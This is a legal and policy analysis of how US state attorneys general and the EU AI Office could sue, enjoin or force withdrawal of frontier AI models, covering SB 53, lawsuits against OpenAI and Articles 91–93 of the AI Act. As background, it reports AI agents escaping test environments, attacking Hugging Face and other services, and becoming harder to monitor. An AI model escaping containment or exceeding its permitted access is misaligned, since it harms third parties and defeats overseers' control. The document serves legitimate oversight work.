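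California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

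Some of those allegations closely resemble SB 53 violations. California claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how it contained dangerous models. Breaking those policies would violate SB 53 if they were part of OpenAI's published framework, and misleading statements would violate it if they concerned catastrophic risk. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because a business practice that breaks another law can also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

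Suing under general law makes sense even though its penalty per violation is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models, and SB 53 alone does not authorize such an order. Several private groups took the same route four days before the state sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court for an injunction against five AI developers.

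### Newer state measures

Governor Newsom responded to the incidents of 2026 with an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can direct state agencies, but giving the Attorney General a new power over private companies would take a statute.

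The 2025 drafts of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, aimed to improve outside checks on AI, but neither let an auditor or a state official forbid a release. SB 813 relied on state-approved private bodies to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 set up a state register of AI auditors. Independent assessments could give the Attorney General better evidence that a company had broken its framework.

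New York came closer to creating a power to stop releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

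Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, removed the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. A court can grant an injunction only to enforce a legal duty, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 has no general duty to hold back a dangerous model. If a company follows its own published rules, New York's attorney general will therefore have much the same difficulty stopping a release as California's.

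Illinois has also followed California's approach, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Its law, SB 315, is similarly based on disclosure, so it is unlikely to include a power to block releases, though that depends on the remedies in its enforcement clause.

SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, therefore could not pass an ordinance requiring the company to get the city's approval before releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe.

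## Can a state attorney general ask a court for a halt under general law?

Yes, and Florida's attorney general did so on 28 September 2026, when he asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval. No ruling appears to be public. Unlike SB 53, general laws on business conduct and public nuisance let a state ask for an injunction. But those laws don't make it illegal for a model to be dangerous, so the state must also prove something like deception, an unfair practice or harm to the public.

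### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. False claims about a model's safety could qualify, but the obvious remedy is an order to correct the claims. California courts have disagreed for years about what "unfair" means.

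The ban on unlawful practices is more useful for seeking a halt because it lets a court treat a breach of almost any other law as a breach of the UCL. Lawyers call this borrowing. If a company broke SB 53 by ignoring its own frontier AI framework, the Attorney General could borrow that violation and ask for an injunction under the UCL.

The UCL also lets the state sue before a company breaks its framework, because the law applies to anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. Suppose an employee gives the Attorney General an email in which managers cancel a safety test that the framework requires and set the release for Friday. The state could sue before Friday and ask a judge to forbid the release until the company runs the test.

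No court appears to have ruled on whether the state can base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on a violation of SB 53. A company would argue that the legislature chose a penalty as the remedy after a bill allowing injunctions was vetoed the year before, so the state should not be able to get an injunction through another statute. The state could point to section 5(c) of SB 53, which preserves rights and remedies under existing law. The UCL also adds its remedies to those of other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, and SB 53's penalty clause does not expressly exclude them.

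Precedent favours the state too. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under state law for violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the federal law itself. The Attorney General would probably win this argument, but a judge would still have little to enforce if the framework were vaguely worded.

Borrowing could also let the state seek a UCL injunction against a developer that misled the public about catastrophic risk but is too small to owe SB 53's penalty. District attorneys and San Francisco's city attorney can also sue under the UCL. An employee who reported to one of them would have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection, because SB 53 does not list local prosecutors as recipients of reports. Private groups can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property.

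### How quickly a California judge could act

A California judge deciding on a preliminary injunction normally weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The test is easier for a government enforcing a law that specifically allows injunctions. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the judge compares the actual harms to both sides.

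A developer could probably point to serious harm from a delayed release, such as lost customers or a lost lead over competitors. The state would then need evidence of what the model might do, and an insider's test results could matter a great deal.

California's case against Uber and Lyft suggests how long a halt could take. The state and three cities sued the companies in May 2020, partly under the UCL, for treating their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in August, but an appeal court put it on hold within days. That court upheld the injunction in October, and voters changed the law in November, before the order had taken effect. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order much faster, sometimes within a day, but an appeal court can suspend that too.

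### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The traditional examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads. States have since sued makers of tobacco, opioids and lead paint for public nuisance, with mixed results. California courts held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, but the case lasted from 2000 to 2019 and ended in a $305 million settlement. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids.

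A company can be liable for a nuisance without breaking a statute, so nuisance law is useful when an insider reports a danger that no AI law prohibits. A court can also stop a nuisance that is about to happen. The danger is hard to prove, though, because an unreleased model has not yet affected any community, and a judge will want more than a theory about what it could do. The case is easier to make against a company whose agents have already broken out of a test, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack includes a nuisance claim.

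### Florida sues OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the case on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about ChatGPT's effect on its users. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, helped people plan shootings and collected children's data, while OpenAI advertised it as safe.

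The complaint has ten counts:

- four under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, for unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and for collecting children's data in breach of federal privacy standards;
- negligence and gross negligence;
- defective design and failure to warn, under product liability law;
- fraudulent misrepresentation;
- public nuisance.

Florida's complaint cites warnings from insiders, all drawn from public sources. They include statements by former OpenAI researcher William Saunders and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and a 2024 open letter in which former employees warned that AI companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight. The state uses such warnings to argue gross negligence. It says that OpenAI's own scientists urged caution and that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review.

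In June, Florida asked the court for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent injunctions against the OpenAI practices it called illegal, including misleading safety claims. It did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing models.

OpenAI then moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. The company argued that the case raised federal questions, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had tried to prevent the move by stating in its complaint that it made no federal claims and cited the federal children's privacy law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law. Mealey's reported on 10 September, in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), that the federal court sent the case back after finding that it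 lacked jurisdiction and that federal law had not completely displaced the state's claims.

The detour took about two months. Florida was not seeking an urgent order at the time, so it probably lost little. A state trying to stop a release ten days away could lose its chance while the parties argued over which court should hear the case, unless the federal judge was willing to consider an emergency order first.

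### The request to stop new models

Uthmeier filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September, less than three weeks after the case returned to state court. He asked the judge to prohibit OpenAI from "developing any artificial intelligence models without independent third-party guardrails and approval", in the words of WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. The motion makes five other requests, all about how ChatGPT treats its users.

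Much of Florida's new evidence was about AI agents. The state cited the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). It also cited a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

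The state relied on two people with inside knowledge of the industry. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on 8 September that he was leaving. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

The other was Paul Christiano, a board member of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. That month, he had said that rapid progress in AI created a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

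Uthmeier also pointed out that Altman had recently agreed with calls to slow the development of frontier models. Florida argued that OpenAI had in effect asked the government to "tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. It said it would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

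*Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert tracker, lists the motion as under deliberation. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a late October Hindustan Times overview of the state's technology cases, mentions the request but no decision.

### Would a Florida judge grant it?

A Florida judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if the party asking for it shows four things: a substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm without the order, no adequate alternative such as damages, and a benefit to the public interest. In *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien* (1995), a Florida appeal court said that when a government enforces its police power (its general power to protect public health and safety), the judge presumes irreparable harm and doesn't consider whether another remedy would be adequate.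 The state still has to show that it will probably win.

Florida's deception claims look strong enough to take seriously, because the state can compare advertisements that call ChatGPT safe for teenagers with reports of what the chatbot told young users. In November, a state appeal court also declined to overturn a ruling that let Florida's similar child-safety case against Meta continue (Bolado, 2026, *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit*). The court declined because Meta had not shown irreparable harm, so the decision is little indication of whether Florida will win.

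In August 2025, a federal judge refused a similar request from Florida to order Snapchat to keep children off its service, because the Florida law behind the request was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). Florida's case against OpenAI relies on different, much older laws, but it could still face free-speech and preemption defences.

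Each of the motion's six requests needs a legal claim to support it, and a strong case about ChatGPT does not automatically support an order about future models.

| What Florida wants OpenAI to stop | Closest claim in the June complaint | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Developing any model without independent guardrails and approval | Designing and offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing; public nuisance | Weak |
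| Offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida | Offering a dangerous product without adequate age checks | Close |
| Collecting data from children under 13 without proper notice | Breach of children's privacy standards | Close |
| Misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, or failing to warn about them | Deceptive practices | Close |
| Misrepresenting ChatGPT as having human attributes | Deceptive practices | Close |
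| Prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Features that promote compulsive use | Close |

The trade practices act covers conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something of value. OpenAI can argue that training a model in a data centre is none of these. It can also point out that the act excludes claims for personal injury or death, which makes it an awkward basis for an order meant to prevent a catastrophe. The negligence and product liability counts don't do much to support a halt either, because Florida asked only for damages under them.

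Florida's best answer is that OpenAI develops models to sell them. The act allows an injunction against anyone who is "likely to violate" it, so the state could argue that training is the first step towards offering Floridians another inadequately tested product. That argument supports an order against releasing the next model in Florida better than one against building it. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) describes the motion as if it sought this narrower order, but the request, as WLRN lists it, covers development and has no geographical limit.

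Nuisance law might apply more broadly, since it is not limited to trade. But Florida's nuisance statute deals mostly with buildings and land, so the state may have to rely on judge-made nuisance law, which it also cites. The state would then need to show that development in other states threatens the public in Florida.

The evidence of imminent harm is also mixed. The agent incidents are recent and serious, and OpenAI has admitted to several of them. But the attacks Florida cites hit targets such as Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and the deaths in the June complaint involve models already on the market. An order against new models would leave those models running, and OpenAI could argue that the order would delay safer replacements.

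OpenAI's pause makes an order look less urgent, but Florida can reply that the company could resume training whenever it chooses. Courts are often wary of defendants who stop the disputed conduct just before a judge considers it.

The state also needs evidence that a court will accept. Coxon's posts are out-of-court statements by someone who no longer works for OpenAI, so the company could object to them as hearsay. Altman's statements are easier to use because a party's own words are generally admissible against it. The same may be true of Christiano's, since the OpenAI Foundation is a defendant. None of the three described a specific test of a specific model, which an insider could do in a sworn statement.

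Finally, a Florida injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. The request for "guardrails and approval" leaves open who would approve a model and by what standard. A judge could appoint an expert or approve a testing plan, but that would create something like a licensing system without a statute authorizing it. The judge could more easily grant some of the requests about children and advertising and refuse the one about development.

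### Other states have asked for less

Fifteen attorneys general, including Florida's, had already told OpenAI in an August letter to stop the kind of tests that led to the Hugging Face attack until it showed it could run them responsibly. The letter also asked the company to preserve documents and not to punish whistleblowers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Because the letter was only a demand, OpenAI could ignore it without being in contempt of court.

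Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete children's data, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. These requests fit consumer-protection law much better than Florida's request about development. If the states win, OpenAI may have to change ChatGPT or its advertising, but it could keep training and releasing models.

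### OpenAI's promises as a charity

Attorneys general also supervise charities, and a charity controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan. It made commitments to California in a memorandum of understanding and to Delaware as conditions of a statement of no objection.

Under those commitments, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

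This power is unusual because the committee does not need to find that anyone has broken a law. It can stop a release if it believes the model is too dangerous, and it can act immediately, without persuading a judge. But the attorneys general cannot make that decision on the committee's behalf.

The attorneys general can try to enforce the commitments in court, both as agreements and through their general powers over charities. Their case would be strong if OpenAI abolished the committee, withheld information from it or released a model it had blocked, but much weaker if the committee studied the evidence and approved the release. A judge would be reluctant to replace the committee's judgment with the state's unless its members had acted in bad faith or neglected their duties. Employees are not parties to the commitments and probably could not sue to enforce them.

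An OpenAI employee who sees a dangerous test result should find out whether the committee has seen it. If managers kept it from the committee, the employee can report to the attorney general of California or Delaware that OpenAI may have broken its promises. Either attorney general could then demand that the committee review the result before the release, and ask a court for an order if OpenAI refused. No attorney general is publicly known to have tried this. A report to California's attorney general might also qualify for protection under SB 53, but the act does not list Delaware's attorney general as a recipient of protected reports.

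## Can the EU AI Office take a model off the market?

The AI Office can legally have a model taken off the market, though no case of this is public. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had the power to request that a developer withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses. Procedural rules in effect since 10 August also let the Commission keep a model off the EU market in an emergency, but a company could plausibly argue that the Commission had no authority to give itself that power. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask for information.

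The Commission can request a withdrawal without a judge's approval, which puts it in a stronger position than any US attorney general. *Article 88* gives it exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, and it delegates this work to the AI Office. A national regulator that hears from an insider can therefore only ask the Commission to act. Some older models are out of reach for now, because developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

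### From a question to an evaluation

Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documents that the AI Act requires a developer to keep, along with anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The developer "shall supply" the information, even though the AI Office headed its first formal requests "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports. For AI products such as chatbots, a company does not have to answer a simple request, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 91 has no such exception for models, so a developer that took the heading literally would risk a fine.

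A false, incomplete or misleading answer is punishable even if the model turns out to be safe. Suppose a company tells the Commission that its agents escaped from a test environment three times, but an employee knows of nine escapes. If the employee reports the difference, the Commission can pursue the violation without proving that the model is dangerous.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission about its developer (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them, a right that employees who use the whistleblower tool do not have. The AI Office's general complaints form is not anonymous and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, so it cannot replace the whistleblower tool.

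The Scientific Panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", under Article 90. The panel has 60 members, who serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor new models, and AI that improves itself. No qualified alert has become public.

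If a developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that the Office may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the developer explains its tests and safeguards.

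The Commission can request access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules. The Commission can also request every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This could matter if the developer has an internal version without the public version's filters. An insider who knows which version produced an alarming test result could tell the Office what to request.

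The Commission may also require the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, if this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. The developer could otherwise see from the logs which weakness the evaluators were looking for and might guess that an employee had reported it.

CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, objected to both provisions when the Commission consulted on a draft. It argued that employee-level access would expose trade secrets and that switching off logs would conflict with a developer's duty to keep its model secure. The final rules keep both provisions but require the access to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

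### What Article 93 allows

Article 93 lets the European Commission request several kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate", and any further conditions depend on the measure.

| What the Commission can request | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|
| Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None, though the request assumes that the developer falls short of them |
| Measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern of such a risk at EU level |
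| Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

Articles 53 and 54 set out developers' basic duties, such as keeping technical documents, having a copyright policy, publishing a summary of the training data and, for companies outside the EU, appointing a representative inside it. Article 55 contains the duties that matter most for a dangerous model, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

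Article 93 does not mention Article 55, so on a literal reading the Commission can request that a company correct its copyright policy but not its incident reporting. The omission matters less than it might because the Commission can still demand details of an unreported incident under Article 91 and fine the company for infringing Article 55.

The bigger obstacle is that the Commission can request safeguards only for a concern that comes from an evaluation under Article 92. If an employee hands over test results showing that a released model helps users make a pathogen more dangerous, the Commission cannot request a better filter based on those results alone, however convincing they are.

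Read literally, Article 93 would let the Commission request the model's withdrawal from the market based on the employee's documents alone, although it would have to evaluate the model before requesting a safeguard such as a filter. Legislators may not have intended this result. A developer could argue that the stronger measure must require at least as much evidence as the weaker one. The Commission could reply that legislators knew how to require an evaluation and chose to do so only for safeguards.

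Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, would probably limit when the Commission could request a model's withdrawal. A measure must go no further than its purpose requires, so if a filter would remove the danger, the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary. It would probably want to evaluate a widely used model before requesting its withdrawal, unless the delay would be dangerous.

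Article 93 also does not explicitly require a developer to have broken the law before the Commission can request a withdrawal. This makes it more useful against a dangerous model than SB 53, under which the California Attorney General needs a violation to act. A developer could argue that the Commission has these powers only to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and so must identify a duty the company has neglected. That argument would seldom help developers of the most capable models much, since they have a duty to reduce systemic risks.

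Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue, in which the developer of a model with systemic risk can settle the matter by offering binding commitments, such as keeping a hacking tool switched off until outside experts have tested it. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by changing their behaviour without admitting an infringement.

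The Commission has limited power to enforce a binding commitment. Article 101, on fines, does not list breaking a commitment as a ground for a fine. The procedural rules let the Commission reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitment, but the Commission might then have to prove the original infringement.

### Is a request binding?

A request under Article 93 works in practice as an order. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists failure to comply with a requested measure among the grounds for a fine, which for a large company can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, which would be easy to show if it had read the request and refused.

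For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for developers that withhold information or refuse access to a model. Christoph gives 1% for these failures, but that limit applies to misleading information about AI products, under a different article.

A developer could still decide to pay the fine and keep its model on sale. Some other EU digital laws make this harder by penalizing companies for each day they fail to comply. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for example, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

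The Commission does not seem to have the power to impose periodic penalty payments over AI models. Article 101 mentions them only in a sentence on how to set the amount, and the procedural rules mention them only when dealing with time limits. Neither text authorizes them, and a court would be unlikely to infer a power to impose such a heavy sanction from a passing reference.

At the Digital Services Act's rate, a company would take about seven months to owe as much as the AI Act's maximum fine. A single fine can therefore be a serious threat, but unlike with a growing penalty, the company knows the most it can cost. If the refusal continued, the Commission could try to impose another fine, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

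A withdrawal would cover only the EU market. The developer could keep selling the model in the US and using it in its own offices.

### The emergency power in the procedural rules

Under Article 5(3) of the procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before a full investigation. The measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

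This is the clearest power in the AI Act system to stop a release before it happens, although lawyers dispute how far the Act covers unreleased models. An insider's evidence could be decisive because the Commission would not have to finish an evaluation, and internal test results might be the only proof available in time.

The Commission's power to order interim measures against AI models has a weak legal foundation. The Commission put this power in an implementing regulation, which is supposed to supply the details of a law, whereas Parliament and the member states wrote the same kind of power into the Digital Services Act itself. The two provisions on which the Commission based the regulation allow it to set rules for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines, but neither mentions emergency bans.

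CCIA Europe raised this objection in April. It said that EU legislators had granted interim powers only over AI systems. It also said that stopping a model could disrupt many products built on it and be unworkable for open-source models. It asked the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and guarantee companies a hearing. The Commission kept the provision and added neither safeguard.

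The Commission's best defence is that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal, so the procedural rules only set out how to do so quickly. But a request backed by a fine differs from a direct order, and a court could well side with the companies.

It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for disobeying an emergency order for interim measures. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the AI Act and for ignoring a request under Article 93, but it does not mention interim measures. The Commission could avoid the problem by issuing an Article 93 request to restrict or withdraw the model at the same time as the order. It could then fine the company for refusing the request, whatever a court decided about the order.

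The provision also applies only "before opening proceedings". If the Commission formally opens a case against a developer and then discovers an urgent danger in the same conduct, the developer could argue that it is too late for interim measures, although the Commission could still use Article 93.

### The company's right to answer

Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights that makers of other products have under the Market Surveillance Regulation, a 2019 EU law. Before taking a measure, the Commission must give the developer at least ten working days to respond. It must also give its reasons and tell the developer how to appeal. An ordinary withdrawal therefore takes at least two weeks from the day the Commission notifies the developer of its plan. In an emergency, the Commission can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards.

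Imposing a fine takes longer. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft had allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks. This procedure also applies to fines for ignoring a request, so a company that refused to withdraw its model would have at least three more weeks before it had to pay anything.

The procedure creates a risk for insiders because the company can ask to see the evidence once the Commission has issued its preliminary findings. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A small number of named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full documents but must not share them with the company.

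Under the rules, people who volunteer documents agree that the Commission may give this access. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if disclosure would harm the person more than the company's defence can justify. An employee who wants to send a signed statement should therefore ask beforehand how the AI Office would protect their name. Reporting anonymously offers only limited protection, because a memo that went to six people may itself reveal the source.

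The Commission has five years to fine a developer for an infringement. If the infringement is continuing, the five years start when it ends. Someone who reports after leaving the company may therefore still be in time for the Commission to fine it, even if they are too late to stop the release.

### The route through products such as ChatGPT

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the AI systems that companies build with them. For example, GPT-5.6 is a model, while ChatGPT is an AI system. When the same company makes the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both.

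*Article 75* originally gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such products. These are the powers that national authorities use to remove unsafe toys and electrical goods from shops. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) expanded the Office's role. According to Mondaq, it now also supervises products that another company in the same group has built on the model, as well as AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

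The Office has exclusive authority over these products, with exceptions. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several, including AI in products that have their own safety laws, certain high-risk systems, and AI used by police forces, border agencies, courts or financial institutions.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises and interview people during the inspection. Under *Article 75c*, the Office can fine a company for disobeying an order or breaking a binding commitment, and it can impose periodic penalty payments.

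The power to issue these orders comes from the Market Surveillance Regulation. An authority can require a company to correct a product, and can prohibit its sale or order a withdrawal or recall if the company does not. As a last resort against a serious risk, the authority can require internet services to restrict access to a website. In principle, this would let the AI Office cut off a chatbot in Europe without the company's cooperation. But legislators wrote that rule with websites selling dangerous goods in mind, so using it against a chatbot would be new.

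| | Model | Product built on the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Duties aimed at catastrophic risk | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Few |
| Strongest ordinary measure | Request to withdraw or recall | Order to withdraw or recall |
| Penalties that grow with time | No clear power | Yes |
| Inspection of premises | No express power | Yes |
| Fine for breaking a binding commitment | No express power | Yes |

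The product route offers better orders for halting a deployment, but the legal grounds for issuing them are a poorer fit. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The rules already in force ban a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. A chatbot that could help someone plan a biological attack might comply with all these rules.

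The Market Surveillance Regulation allows action against a product that is likely to endanger the health or safety of its users. This power fits a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves much better than one that endangers strangers by helping a terrorist. Removing the chatbot would also leave the model available to other companies that use it in their own products. To stop them, the AI Office would have to use Article 93 of the AI Act.

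### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first information requests in August to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mondaq's account divides the requests into two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies had to explain their copyright compliance and supply summaries of their training data, because they had not published any or joined informal talks with the Office. If Mondaq's account is right, the Office contacted most of the companies mainly about copyright and transparency.

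The Commission's public statements became tougher in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She added that companies may make such claims as marketing.

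OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about break-ins by their agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Office asked more questions on 6 November. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. An employee who knew what the agents had done could save the Office weeks of questions.

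Uuk notes that the November requests also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could lead to a fine but would not by themselves take a model off the market.

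The companies could also argue that the Act does not apply because the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official has said the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase but will apply them if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

### How quickly could the Commission act?

On paper, the AI Office could act very quickly. If an insider supplied strong evidence that a released model was about to cause serious harm, the Commission could request a withdrawal without a judge, without a completed evaluation and, because of the urgency, without hearing the company first. It would not need to prove that anyone had already been harmed. Few developers would casually defy such a request, since they could lose 3% of their worldwide turnover and their relationship with the regulator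 of a very large market.

The AI Office normally starts with a slower approach. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers when these are not sufficient. The dialogues can let engineers quickly fix a problem that lawyers might argue about for months, but they also give a company that wants to delay a reason to keep talking.

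The Office has limited staff for anything more forceful. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it employed more than 140 people in June, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most people in that unit had technical backgrounds. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

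Outside experts can fill some of the gap, and the Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel without a call for applications. It has also appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, to advise on testing and evaluation, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and when choosing among them the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers in the past year or more. This may count against some of the most experienced.

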